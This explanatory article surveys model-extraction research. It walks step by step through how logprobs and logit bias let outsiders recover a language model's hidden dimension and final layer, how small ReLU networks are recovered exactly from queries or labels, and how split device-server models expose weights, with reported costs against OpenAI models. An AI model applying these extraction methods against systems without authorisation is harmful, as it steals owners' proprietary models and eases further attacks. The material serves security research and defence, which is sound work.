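# Stealing a language model through its API or through layers that run on the user's device

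## What an API returns and which parts of a model can be taken

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means recovering a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without access to its files. Attackers usually reach a large language model through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send text to a model on a company's servers and get text back. The files on those servers hold the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. Companies often withhold more than the weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, point out that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out even the model's size and architecture. Companies say they withhold such details for competitive reasons and for safety, since a model is easier to attack when attackers know more about it.

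Every answer is computed from the model's weights, so it carries some information about them. How much of that information an outsider can use depends on what the API returns and on whether the whole model runs on the server.

### One request, step by step

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. They come from a fixed list of V tokens called the vocabulary. The model first looks up each token of the prompt in its input embedding table, which holds one row of h numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each row then passes through the middle layers, which do most of the computation. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and changes the h numbers. The list of h numbers at any point is called the hidden state.

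The final layer comes after the middle layers and is a matrix W with V rows and h columns. Multiplying W by the last hidden state gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The system then draws a token according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Carlini and colleagues write the computation of the probabilities as softmax(W·g(p)), where p is the prompt and g stands for everything before the final layer.

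For example, suppose a toy model has V = 4 and h = 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). If a prompt produces the hidden state (1, 2), the logit for token D is 1·1 + (−1)·2 = −1, and the other logits are calculated in the same way. The last column gives the logprob, which is the natural logarithm of the probability. APIs usually report probabilities in this form.

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob |
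|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 8.9% | −2.42 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 24.2% | −1.42 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 65.7% | −0.42 |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 1.2% | −4.42 |

Each logprob here is the logit minus 3.42. Adding the same number to all four logits would not change the probabilities, so someone who sees only logprobs learns the differences between logits but not their absolute level. Whatever the prompt, C's logit is the sum of A's and B's, because all four logits are computed from only two numbers. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that similar linear relationships hold between the logits of any model with h smaller than V, which makes it possible to recover the final layer from outside.

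### Weights, behaviour and text

An outsider may want the weights themselves, but queries alone cannot determine them exactly, because different weights can give the same answers. In the toy model, swapping the two columns of W and the two numbers in every hidden state changes the hidden state to (2, 1) and the rows to (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), but the logits are still 1, 2, 3 and −1. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives further examples for networks built on ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out of it, or reordering the neurons within a layer, changes none of the network's answers. Queries can therefore identify at most the family of networks that give the same answers. Weight extraction means finding any member of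 that family, or part of one.

Someone who wants to use a model rather than inspect it may be satisfied with copying its behaviour. The usual method is distillation, which means training a second model on the outputs of the first. The copy's internal structure, including its number of layers, can be completely different from the original's.

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging such a copy. Accuracy is how well the copy does on a task, judged by the right answers. Fidelity is how closely it matches the original, mistakes included. The two aims conflict whenever the original makes mistakes, because a faithful copy has to repeat them. Suppose the original answers 80 of 100 arithmetic questions correctly. A copy that also gets 80 right has the same accuracy, but if its 20 mistakes fall on other questions, the two models agree on only 60. A copy with perfect fidelity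 would give the same wrong answers to the same 20 questions.

Researchers use the word "fidelity" in two ways. Jagielski and colleagues measure it on a chosen set of inputs, such as ordinary photographs for an image classifier, and use "functional equivalence" for agreement on every possible input. Carlini and colleagues, writing about language models, call a copy high-fidelity if it gives the same or nearly the same answers on all inputs. A copy can meet the first standard but not the second if it matches the original on everyday questions but differs on strange ones that nobody has tried.

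An attacker who wants a cheap substitute for the model needs accuracy, while one preparing a further attack wants fidelity, since an input that fools a close copy is more likely to fool the original too. Training tends to produce accuracy more easily than fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all of the original's training data and training settings, and the copy still reached at most 93.4% fidelity.

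An attacker can also steal text, which may belong to people who had no part in building the model. A developer who builds a product on someone else's model often puts hidden instructions before the user's words. Finlayson and colleagues point to earlier work that reconstructed such hidden prompts from the probabilities a model returned. Recovering text from the outputs or internal numbers it produced in a model is called inversion. It is a more pressing concern when a user's device sends hidden states over a network.

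### Levels of access

APIs differ in how much of the table above they let a caller see. From least to most:

1. **Text only.** The caller gets the token that the system drew. Repeating the request allows a rough count, and C comes up about two times in three, but D appears only about once in 83 draws. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, most would practically never appear.
2. **Top-K logprobs.** The caller also gets the logprobs of the K likeliest tokens. With K = 2 the toy model returns −0.42 for C and −1.42 for B, and nothing for A or D.
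3. **Top-K logprobs with logit bias.** Logit bias is a setting that adds a number of the caller's choosing to the logits of chosen tokens before softmax. A caller who adds 5 to D raises its logit to 4, and the API now returns D and C, with D ahead by 1. Subtracting the 5 shows that D normally lies 4 below C. Repeating this for A completes the list, up to the common shift.
4. **Full logits.** The caller gets 1, 2, 3 and −1 for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that offered this. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that full outputs are large and expensive to send, and that companies may also fear misuse.

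The gap between levels 2 and 3 is wider than it looks. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, worked out what top-K access leaves open at a single position in the text. They first take an API that shows only the relative scores of the top K tokens. None of the V − K hidden tokens can score higher than the lowest visible logit, τ, so their combined weight before normalisation lies somewhere between zero and (V − K)·e^τ. If Z is the sum of e raised to each visible logit, the hidden tokens may hold any share of the probability from zero up to

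U = (V − K)·e^τ / (Z + (V − K)·e^τ).

U is also the largest possible total variation distance between two sets of probabilities that both fit what the caller has seen. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets assign to the same group of tokens. For the toy model with K = 2, τ is 2 and U is 0.35. True logprobs narrow the possibilities because the visible probabilities then add up to a known 89.9%. The hidden tokens, A and D, account for the remaining 10.1%, but the caller does not know how much of it belongs to each.

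On Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 151,936, Nie and colleagues found an average U of 0.908 for K = 20. With true logprobs, the hidden share averaged 17.6%. Twenty tokens therefore usually account for most of the probability, but more than 151,900 logits remain hidden, and an attack on the final layer needs them. All the attacks that Carlini and colleagues describe depend on logit bias to obtain these logits.

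Logit bias without logprobs is hard to place in the ranking. Suppose the toy API returns only the most likely token. A caller can gradually raise the bias on D until the answer changes from C to D, which happens at 4, the gap between their logits. Carlini and colleagues refined this idea and recovered logits to 18 bits of precision at 3.7 queries per logit. When the API also returned the top five logprobs, they reached 23 bits with a quarter of a query per logit. Removing logprobs but keeping logit bias therefore means the attack needs more queries, but doesn't prevent it.

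Generated text can be more useful than logits for copying a model's behaviour. Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B extra training on school mathematics, which raised its score on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to pass the gain on to fresh copies of the base model. Training on top-K outputs for the test's kind of question passed on 12% of the gain, training on full logits 56%, and training on the improved model's worked solutions 96%. The worked solutions contain all the reasoning steps, while the logits in these runs described only the next token at positions within the prompt. The copies started from the same base model as the original, which makes copying easier than it would be for an attacker without that base model. Still, an API that returns only text may protect the model's weights fairly well but do very little to stop others from copying its skills.

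Commercial APIs have moved towards returning only text, at least for the newest models. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* still lists logprobs for up to 20 tokens per position and a logit bias between −100 and 100, with a warning that support varies by model. In 2025 Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its own cloud, listed both settings as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. But in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported getting some logprobs from models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off in the examples shown. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without logprobs on 3 September 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

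Anthropic's interface for requests in OpenAI's format ignores both logprobs and logit bias, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide from July 2025, explains how to get logprobs for up to 20 tokens. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's forum, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them. This was one developer's test, and it doesn't show whether Google intended the change.

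### Models split between device and server

Split inference divides the model between the server and the user's phone or computer. The first layers, called the head, run on the user's device and turn the text into hidden states, which the device sends to the server. The server runs the middle layers, called the body. The last layers, called the tail, may also run on the server, or the server may send the body's hidden states back so that the device can run the tail and sample the next token.

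One reason to run a model's first layers on the user's device is that the user's text stays there, because the server receives lists of numbers instead of words. If the last layers are on the device too, the server has no direct access to the reply either. The other reason is that the server has less work to do. Whether the text is really safe depends on how well it can be recovered from the numbers (inversion), and how much work the server saves depends on the size of the layers that move.

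Splitting the model gives an attacker a different starting point, because the device must hold the weights of the head and tail to run them. The device's owner can try to read those weights from memory without sending any queries. One countermeasure is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor whose contents the owner is not supposed to be able to read. With the tail on the device, the owner may also see the hidden state directly. In the toy model, the owner would then have both (1, 2) and W, which is more than any API setting in the ranking above gives, and could compute all four logits from them.

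The smallest head a company could move to the user's device is the input embedding table, and the smallest tail is the final layer. In LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion weights, V = 32,000 and h = 8,192, so the final layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model. The input table has the same shape, so the two together make up at most 0.8%. Moving only these to the device would save the server very little computation, especially because the input table requires a lookup and no multiplication.

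The proportions are quite different in small models. Qwen3-0.6B has h = 1,024 and a vocabulary of 151,936, so its table holds about 156 million weights. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) lists 440,467,456 parameters for the model. That count evidently leaves out the table, since adding it gives 596 million, which matches the 0.6 billion in the name. The table is therefore 26% of the model, about as large as ten of its 28 middle layers combined. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 0.6B model uses one matrix as both its input table and its final layer, whereas the 8B model has a separate matrix for each. Anyone who reads the 0.6B model's input table therefore also has its final layer.

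The difference arises because the table grows in proportion to h, while the matrices in each middle layer grow roughly with the square of h, and larger models usually have more layers. A company that splits a very large model can put the table and the final layer on the device and keep more than 99% of the weights on its own servers. To reduce the servers' work substantially, it would also have to move middle layers, which are the hardest for an outsider to recover through an API.

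Evidence on what an attacker can achieve comes from laboratory attacks on small networks, attacks on commercial models with the owner's permission, mathematical proofs, training experiments, reports by companies whose models others have copied, and tests on split models. Results from one of these sources do not easily apply to another. A proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, but a commercial model may not meet them. Company reports describe real campaigns, though outsiders can seldom check the details.

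## Laboratory attacks that recover small networks exactly

An attacker can recover a model exactly by turning its answers into equations and solving them for the weights. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and turns the sum t into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). An attacker who sees p can compute t = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the weights and the bias). That means d + 1 queries are enough, provided none of the equations follows from the others.

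Suppose d = 2 and the attacker sends three queries:

| Query | Returned probability | t | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5 |

The weights are therefore 2 and −0.5, and the bias is −1.

On models trained from public data sets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities were within a billionth of the originals'. At Google's 2016 prices, the attack would have cost less than ten cents. Tramèr and colleagues also trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service, and used 650 queries over 70 seconds to copy one that recognised handwritten digits. According to a later survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), such attacks take one to four queries per parameter.

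A neural network with a hidden layer is harder to recover, because the equations are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues solved them approximately by training a copy until it reproduced the returned probabilities. For a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that chose the same class on 99.96% of test inputs. But this training can produce a network that doesn't quite match the original, so recovering the actual weights takes a method that uses the network's structure.

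### How the attack on a ReLU network works

Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. If the result is positive, the neuron is on and outputs it; otherwise, the neuron is off and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's output changes linearly with its input. The slopes change abruptly at inputs where a neuron switches, which researchers call critical points. Jagielski and colleagues used these points to recover networks with one hidden layer from their outputs alone.

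Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ − 2) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5)

The attacker can query f but knows none of the numbers in the formula.

**Finding a critical point.** The attacker holds x₂ at 0 and varies x₁. To measure a slope, they query two inputs very close together and divide the change in output by the distance between them, a method called finite differences. The slope is 1 at x₁ = 0 and 7 at x₁ = 3, so a neuron must switch somewhere in between. Repeatedly halving the interval would find the point, but Jagielski and colleagues found a quicker way. The attacker extends the two straight lines, 5 + x₁ and 7x₁ − 1, until they cross at x₁ = 1, where both equal 6. A query at (1, 0) also returns 6, which suggests that only one neuron switches in the interval, since any other output would have meant that more than one did.

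**Comparing slopes.** The attacker now measures the slope just before and just after (1, 0) in three directions:

| Direction | Slope before | Slope after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | −11 | 1 | 12 |
| (1, 1) | −4 | 2 | 6 |

Neuron 2 is on throughout, so it adds the same amount to the slopes before and after, and the changes come only from neuron 1. The changes of 6 and 12 are the sizes of its two weights, 2 and 4, each multiplied by its outgoing weight of 3. The attacker sees only these products, but their ratio shows that the weight on x₂ is twice the size of the weight on x₁. The last row shows that the two weights have opposite signs, because the change is 6 and would be 18 if the signs matched. The weights are therefore in the proportion 1 to −2. Because the neuron's sum is zero at (1, 0), the bias on the same scale is −1.

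The attacker now has x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, which is half the true sum. Raising the outgoing weight from 3 to 6 makes up for the missing factor of 2.

**Settling the sign.** The formula −x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 would fit the same measurements as x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, because it is zero in the same places and gives the same changes in slope. But it turns the neuron on where x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 turns it off. To choose between them, the attacker moves in a direction that doesn't change neuron 2's sum. They have already found neuron 2's weights, up to sign and scale, at one of its critical points. These are equal, so a step along (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged. The output rises to 7.8 at (1.1, −0.1) but stays at 6 at (0.9, 0.1). Neuron 1 is therefore on at (1.1, −0.1), where x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 is positive, so that formula has the right sign.

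**Peeling off the layer.** The attacker can now calculate both neurons' outputs for any input. Only the outgoing weights are still unknown, and the network's output depends on them linearly, so the attacker can find them by solving a few more equations. In a deeper network, the attacker then treats the first layer's outputs as inputs to the next layer and repeats the process.

### What the attacks recovered

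Jagielski and colleagues tested their attack on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. A network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on every test image. A network with 100,000 parameters took 1.2 million queries, also about 12 per parameter, and the copy disagreed with the original on 2 of 10,000 images. The disagreements arose because about one slope measurement in 10,000 went wrong. The resulting wrong weight led to a wrong bias, which affects the neuron on every input. Keeping the recovered first layer and training the rest restored most of the lost agreement, raising it from 80% to 99.75% in the worst case.

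No attack can recover every network with this few queries. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks return zero everywhere except in a tiny region, which the attacker has to find by trial and error. With 30 neurons in a layer and inputs that take 256 values each, as pixels do, that could take about 10²⁴ queries. Efficient attacks therefore have to assume that the target isn't one of these networks.

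In a deeper network, the attacker also has to work out which layer each critical point belongs to. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, solved this with geometry. In a network with two inputs, a first-layer neuron switches along a straight line. A second-layer neuron switches along a line that bends wherever it crosses a first-layer line, because the signals reaching the neuron change there. A line that never bends therefore belongs to the first layer, and the attacker can calculate the weight connecting two neurons from the sharpness of the bend where their lines cross. If the lines never cross, the method can't find that weight.

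Rolnick and Körding proved that, under certain conditions, this method recovers a network of any depth, including its number of layers and neurons. In their experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, but the second layer only in two-layer networks.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the problem like breaking a cipher, with the weights as the secret key. They sorted critical points by running the first-layer attack on all of them. Points from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights, and the attacker can discard the unrelated results that come from deeper layers.

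The attack also had to stop errors from growing. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the attack fail completely on the third. To correct the errors, the attacker uses the partly recovered copy to predict where a neuron should switch, looks for the true switching points nearby, and solves for the weights again. This roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

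The table compares the three attacks. In the first column, 784-128-1 means 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output. The last column gives the largest difference between the copy's output and the original's over a billion random inputs.

| Network | Parameters | Attack | Queries | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 28 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 3.0 million | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
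| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Körding | 4.2 million | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 66,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 370,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The error of 28 comes from random inputs. On ordinary digits, the same attack had reproduced almost every label.

These results depend on conditions that favor the attacker, who knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and sees the full output. The network also computes in 64-bit arithmetic and uses a piecewise linear activation, such as ReLU. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov thought that most of these conditions could be relaxed, but not the piecewise linear activation. They also expected that adding noise to the output, or returning only a label, would easily defeat their attack.

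### The cost of finding the signs

Finding the sign was easy in the example because the attacker could change one neuron's sum without changing the other's. This is usually impossible when a layer has more neurons than inputs, and almost every network of practical interest has such a layer. For those layers, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try every combination of signs. There are about a million combinations for 20 neurons and 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, for 256 neurons.

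*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a statistical test. The attacker starts at a critical point of the neuron, picks a small change to the input that affects this neuron much more than the others, and tries both that change and its opposite. The neuron passes on its share of the change only on the side where it is on, so the output usually changes more on that side. A single test can be wrong because the other neurons also respond slightly, but 200 starting points were enough to get the signs right in most layers. The last hidden layer needed a separate method.

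Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a computer with 256 cores. That time doesn't include finding the weights up to sign, for which they relied on the 2020 techniques. The running time now grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons (polynomial time), instead of doubling with each neuron added to a layer.

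### Attacks that see only the label

Many services return a label without scores, so the attacker has no slopes to measure. Tramèr and colleagues had already copied simple models from labels alone, matching them on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with scores.

Labels still reveal where the model's answer changes. Suppose the network in the example returns "yes" when f is above 9 and "no" otherwise. The attacker finds points on the boundary between the two answers by repeatedly halving the distance between a "yes" input and a "no" input. The boundary follows x₁ + x₂ = 4 where neuron 1 is off and 7x₁ − 11x₂ = 10 where it is on. It bends at (3, 1), where the neuron switches. The attacker can see which way each piece of the boundary runs, but not how steeply f rises across it, so the attacker has to combine several bends to determine the weights.

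In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) presented a polynomial-time attack that needs only the network's output labels. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) objected that the running time doesn't always stay polynomial as networks get deeper. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, by Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), then took an algebraic approach to the same problem. It cites another attack that uses only labels, this one on convolutional networks, which are often used for images. So hiding the scores makes exact recovery harder but doesn't rule it out, at least for small networks.

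### Deeper networks, other activations and attention

Recent work has relaxed some of the conditions one at a time. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that the attacker know the architecture. They also cite an attack by Asselineau and colleagues on deep networks with non-linear activations.

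Deep layers remain hard to recover even with access to the model's internals. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack the target's gradients, hidden activations and parameters. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest test network, they recovered no neurons when the network used ordinary ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and 51 to 57 when it used Leaky ReLU, which only shrinks them. A likely reason is that an ordinary ReLU neuron passes on no signal when it is off.

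The polynomial-time attacks also typically need 64-bit arithmetic and have targeted only relatively small or simple networks, according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of extracting weights by measuring a chip's power use. They couldn't be used on that study's targets, larger image networks running in 16-bit arithmetic.

There are also first results for attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a method for recovering a single attention head, one of the units that do this in parallel. The number of queries grows with the square of the input dimension. The paper describes its setting as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications. According to *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), the earlier method can handle several heads only if they work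 in separate parts of the input space that the attacker already knows. The earlier method's extension to a one-layer version of the transformer, the kind of network used in language models, assumes that the attacker already has a way to recover the ReLU layer.

### Five obstacles in language models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues list five reasons why these methods don't carry over to a whole language model. Their own 2024 attack on production models recovers only the final layer.

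The attacks above depend on changing an input slightly, for example from 1 to 1.001, and observing the output. A language model's inputs are discrete tokens, which can't be changed by such small amounts. Finite differences and interval-halving therefore both fail unless the attacker can submit hidden states directly, as some split models allow.

Language models also rarely use ReLU. Their activations are usually smooth, so the slope changes gradually and there is no sharp critical point to find. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say their attack doesn't work on smooth activations.

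The attacks also assume an architecture that language models don't have, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies ReLU and passes the result to the next layer. In a language model, attention multiplies numbers computed from different tokens with each other, and normalisation divides a hidden state by a measure of its own size, so the output isn't linear even between the points where a ReLU switches on or off. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, may be less of a problem. Rolnick and Körding expected their method to work with such connections after slight changes, though they didn't test this.

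Size is the fourth obstacle. LLaMA 65B has about 54,000 times as many weights as the image classifier that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked. Even if the method worked on LLaMA 65B, recovering the model would take 780 billion queries at the 12 queries per parameter that Jagielski and colleagues needed.

Finally, language models return outputs with limited precision. Suppose the network in the example rounded its outputs to 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are about 0.004 apart near 6. With steps of 0.001, the attacker would measure slope changes of 7.8 and 11.7 instead of 6 and 12, and would conclude that one weight is 1.5 times the other when it is twice as large. Larger steps would reduce the effect of rounding, but in a network with many neurons they would be more likely to cross another critical point.

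## Recovering the final layer of production language models

The attack by Carlini and colleagues avoids most of these obstacles by starting from the model's output. The final layer only multiplies the last hidden state by W, and the softmax that follows preserves the differences between logits, so the attacker can ignore everything before W, including any non-linear layers. The attacker also doesn't need to change inputs by tiny amounts, because random prompts work.

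### How the outputs reveal h

The toy model from the first section has four tokens and h = 2. Suppose three prompts give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The third hidden state is the sum of the first two, so the third row of logits is also the sum of the first two rows. For any other prompt, the hidden state is some combination of (1, 2) and (2, 1), such as twice the first minus the second, and the logits are the same combination of the first two rows. Each output contains four numbers, but the outputs vary in only two independent directions.

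In a real model, the V logits vary in at most h directions. The first h outputs usually add one new direction each, and every later output is a combination of earlier ones. An attacker can therefore find h by collecting outputs until no new direction appears and counting the independent directions. This count is the rank of the matrix of outputs.

Rounding complicates the count because it leaves no output an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard calculation that finds the independent directions in a set of vectors and measures how far the vectors spread along each one. For the three rows above, these measurements, called singular values, are 9, 1.73 and 0, so h is 2. With rounding, the last value would be tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the largest proportional drop from one value to the next.

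On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, the drop didn't appear with 1,024 or 1,536 outputs, since each output still added a direction. With more than 2,048 outputs, the number of large singular values stopped growing. The attack's estimate was within one of the true h on five of six open models, including LLaMA 65B. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768. That model barely uses its last 11 directions, which only become visible at higher numerical precision. The attack thus measures how many directions a model uses, which can be slightly fewer than its design allows.

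### From h to W

The same outputs also give the final layer. Writing the first two outputs of the toy model as columns gives each token a row of two numbers:

| Token | True row of W | Recovered row |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| B | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| C | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| D | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The recovered rows differ from the true ones but have the same relations to each other, so C is still A plus B, and D is still A minus B. The attacker has found W·G, where G is an unknown 2-by-2 matrix made up of the two hidden states. For a real model, G is h-by-h, and queries can't fully determine it because earlier layers can compensate for a change in W.

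Carlini and colleagues took the recovered matrix from the SVD of all the outputs, which is more precise than using only h of them. To measure the error on open models, they chose the G that brought the recovered matrix closest to the real one. The remaining error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for randomly initialised weights.

Low precision is much less of a problem here than in the attacks on ReLU networks. Storing LLaMA 7B's weights in 8 or even 4 bits instead of 16 did not meaningfully change the measured value of h.

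An attacker can also tell from the outputs how the model normalises its hidden state before the final layer. Two common methods are LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the h numbers before scaling them and so removes one dimension, and RMSNorm, which only scales them. If the attacker subtracts the average output from every output and the measured h falls by one, the model uses LayerNorm. Carlini and colleagues found this drop in ada and babbage, two small OpenAI models.

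Knowing W·G also reduces the number of API calls needed to obtain later outputs, because h logits determine all the others. In the toy model, if a new prompt gives A a logit of 5 and B a logit of 1, C's logit must be 6 and D's must be 4. Finlayson and colleagues calculated that for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and h = 4,096, one full output takes about 800 API calls instead of 25,000.

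### Reading hidden logits through logit bias

The rank argument requires logits for more than h tokens, but the APIs that Carlini and colleagues attacked returned logprobs for only the top five. An attacker can use logit bias to choose which tokens appear in the top five.

Let z be the true logits and y the returned logprobs. The attacker picks a reference token R, usually the likeliest one, and adds a bias B to another token i, large enough to bring it into the top five. Softmax divides by a sum over all tokens. If L is the logarithm of that sum after the bias, the two logprobs are

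y_R = z_R − L

y_i = z_i + B − L.

The attacker doesn't know L, but it is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B.

The conference version of the paper prints the last term as −B, but the paper's definitions give +B, as does the matching formula in Finlayson and colleagues. In the toy model, with C as the reference and a bias of 5 on D, the API returns −1.44 for C and −0.44 for D. With +B, the formula gives −1.44 + 0.44 + 5 = 4, which matches the true gap between 3 and −1.

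This gives every logit relative to the reference, which is enough for the rank argument. Subtracting C's logit from each toy output gives (−2, −1, 0, −4), (−1, −2, 0, −2) and (−3, −3, 0, −6). The third vector is still the sum of the first two.

With five logprobs per query, the attacker uses one for the reference token and four for new tokens. Recovering one full output over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries. Recovering the whole layer takes at least h such outputs, where h is the model's hidden dimension, so a model with h = 4,096 requires about 102 million queries. Finding h alone takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens.

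Carlini and colleagues also found a way to get more logits from each query. They gave one token, x, a large bias and four others a slightly smaller one. The model then wrote x repeatedly, and each time the API returned logprobs for the same five tokens. Since the text was one token longer each time, each repetition counted as a new prompt. A query with m repetitions thus gave 4m logits.

They designed other versions for APIs that reveal less:

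| What the API returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Four tokens and a reference | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five logprobs | Five tokens, no reference | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob, with a bias of only 0 or −1 | Change in the top token's logprob | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Top token, no logprobs | Interval-halving, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Top token, no logprobs | Many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 |
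| Top token, no logprobs | Many tokens with balanced biases | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The five-token method does worse in practice, although it looks more efficient. The large bias gives the five tokens nearly all the probability, and the calculation depends on the tiny remainder. Rounding distorts that remainder, so the attacker has to repeat queries with other biases.

The third method works even if the hidden token never appears in the output. Lowering D's logit by 1 moves some of D's probability to the other tokens. In the toy model, C's logprob rises from −0.4197 to −0.4121. If d is C's old logprob minus its new one, D's probability is (e^d − 1)/(1/e − 1), which gives the correct 1.2%. The method has low precision because, for a rare token in a large vocabulary, the change is so small that rounding hides most of it.

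Without logprobs, the attacker sees only the output token. If they bias many tokens in the same query, each answer gives many inequalities, because the output token's biased logit must be at least as high as every other token's. The best method sets the biases so that each token is about equally likely to be the output, since a predictable answer teaches the attacker little. Carlini and colleagues calculated that this method needs at most twice as many queries as the best possible method of this kind, assuming the logits are spread evenly over a known range.

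### The attack on OpenAI's models

OpenAI allowed tests on five models that it was offering in January 2024 and confirmed every value of h that the attack found. Carlini and colleagues published h for the three smaller models, which OpenAI had since retired, but withheld it for the two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's request.

| Model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
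| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

At one point the paper describes the whole-layer attack as successful on all five models, but its results table marks the attack as not carried out on the last three, to keep their weights secure. A post about the work by Carlini and colleagues also reports recovering the entire final layer only for ada and babbage. For those two, the recovered weights differed from OpenAI's by at most 0.0007 on average, after allowing for G. The researchers then deleted the data.

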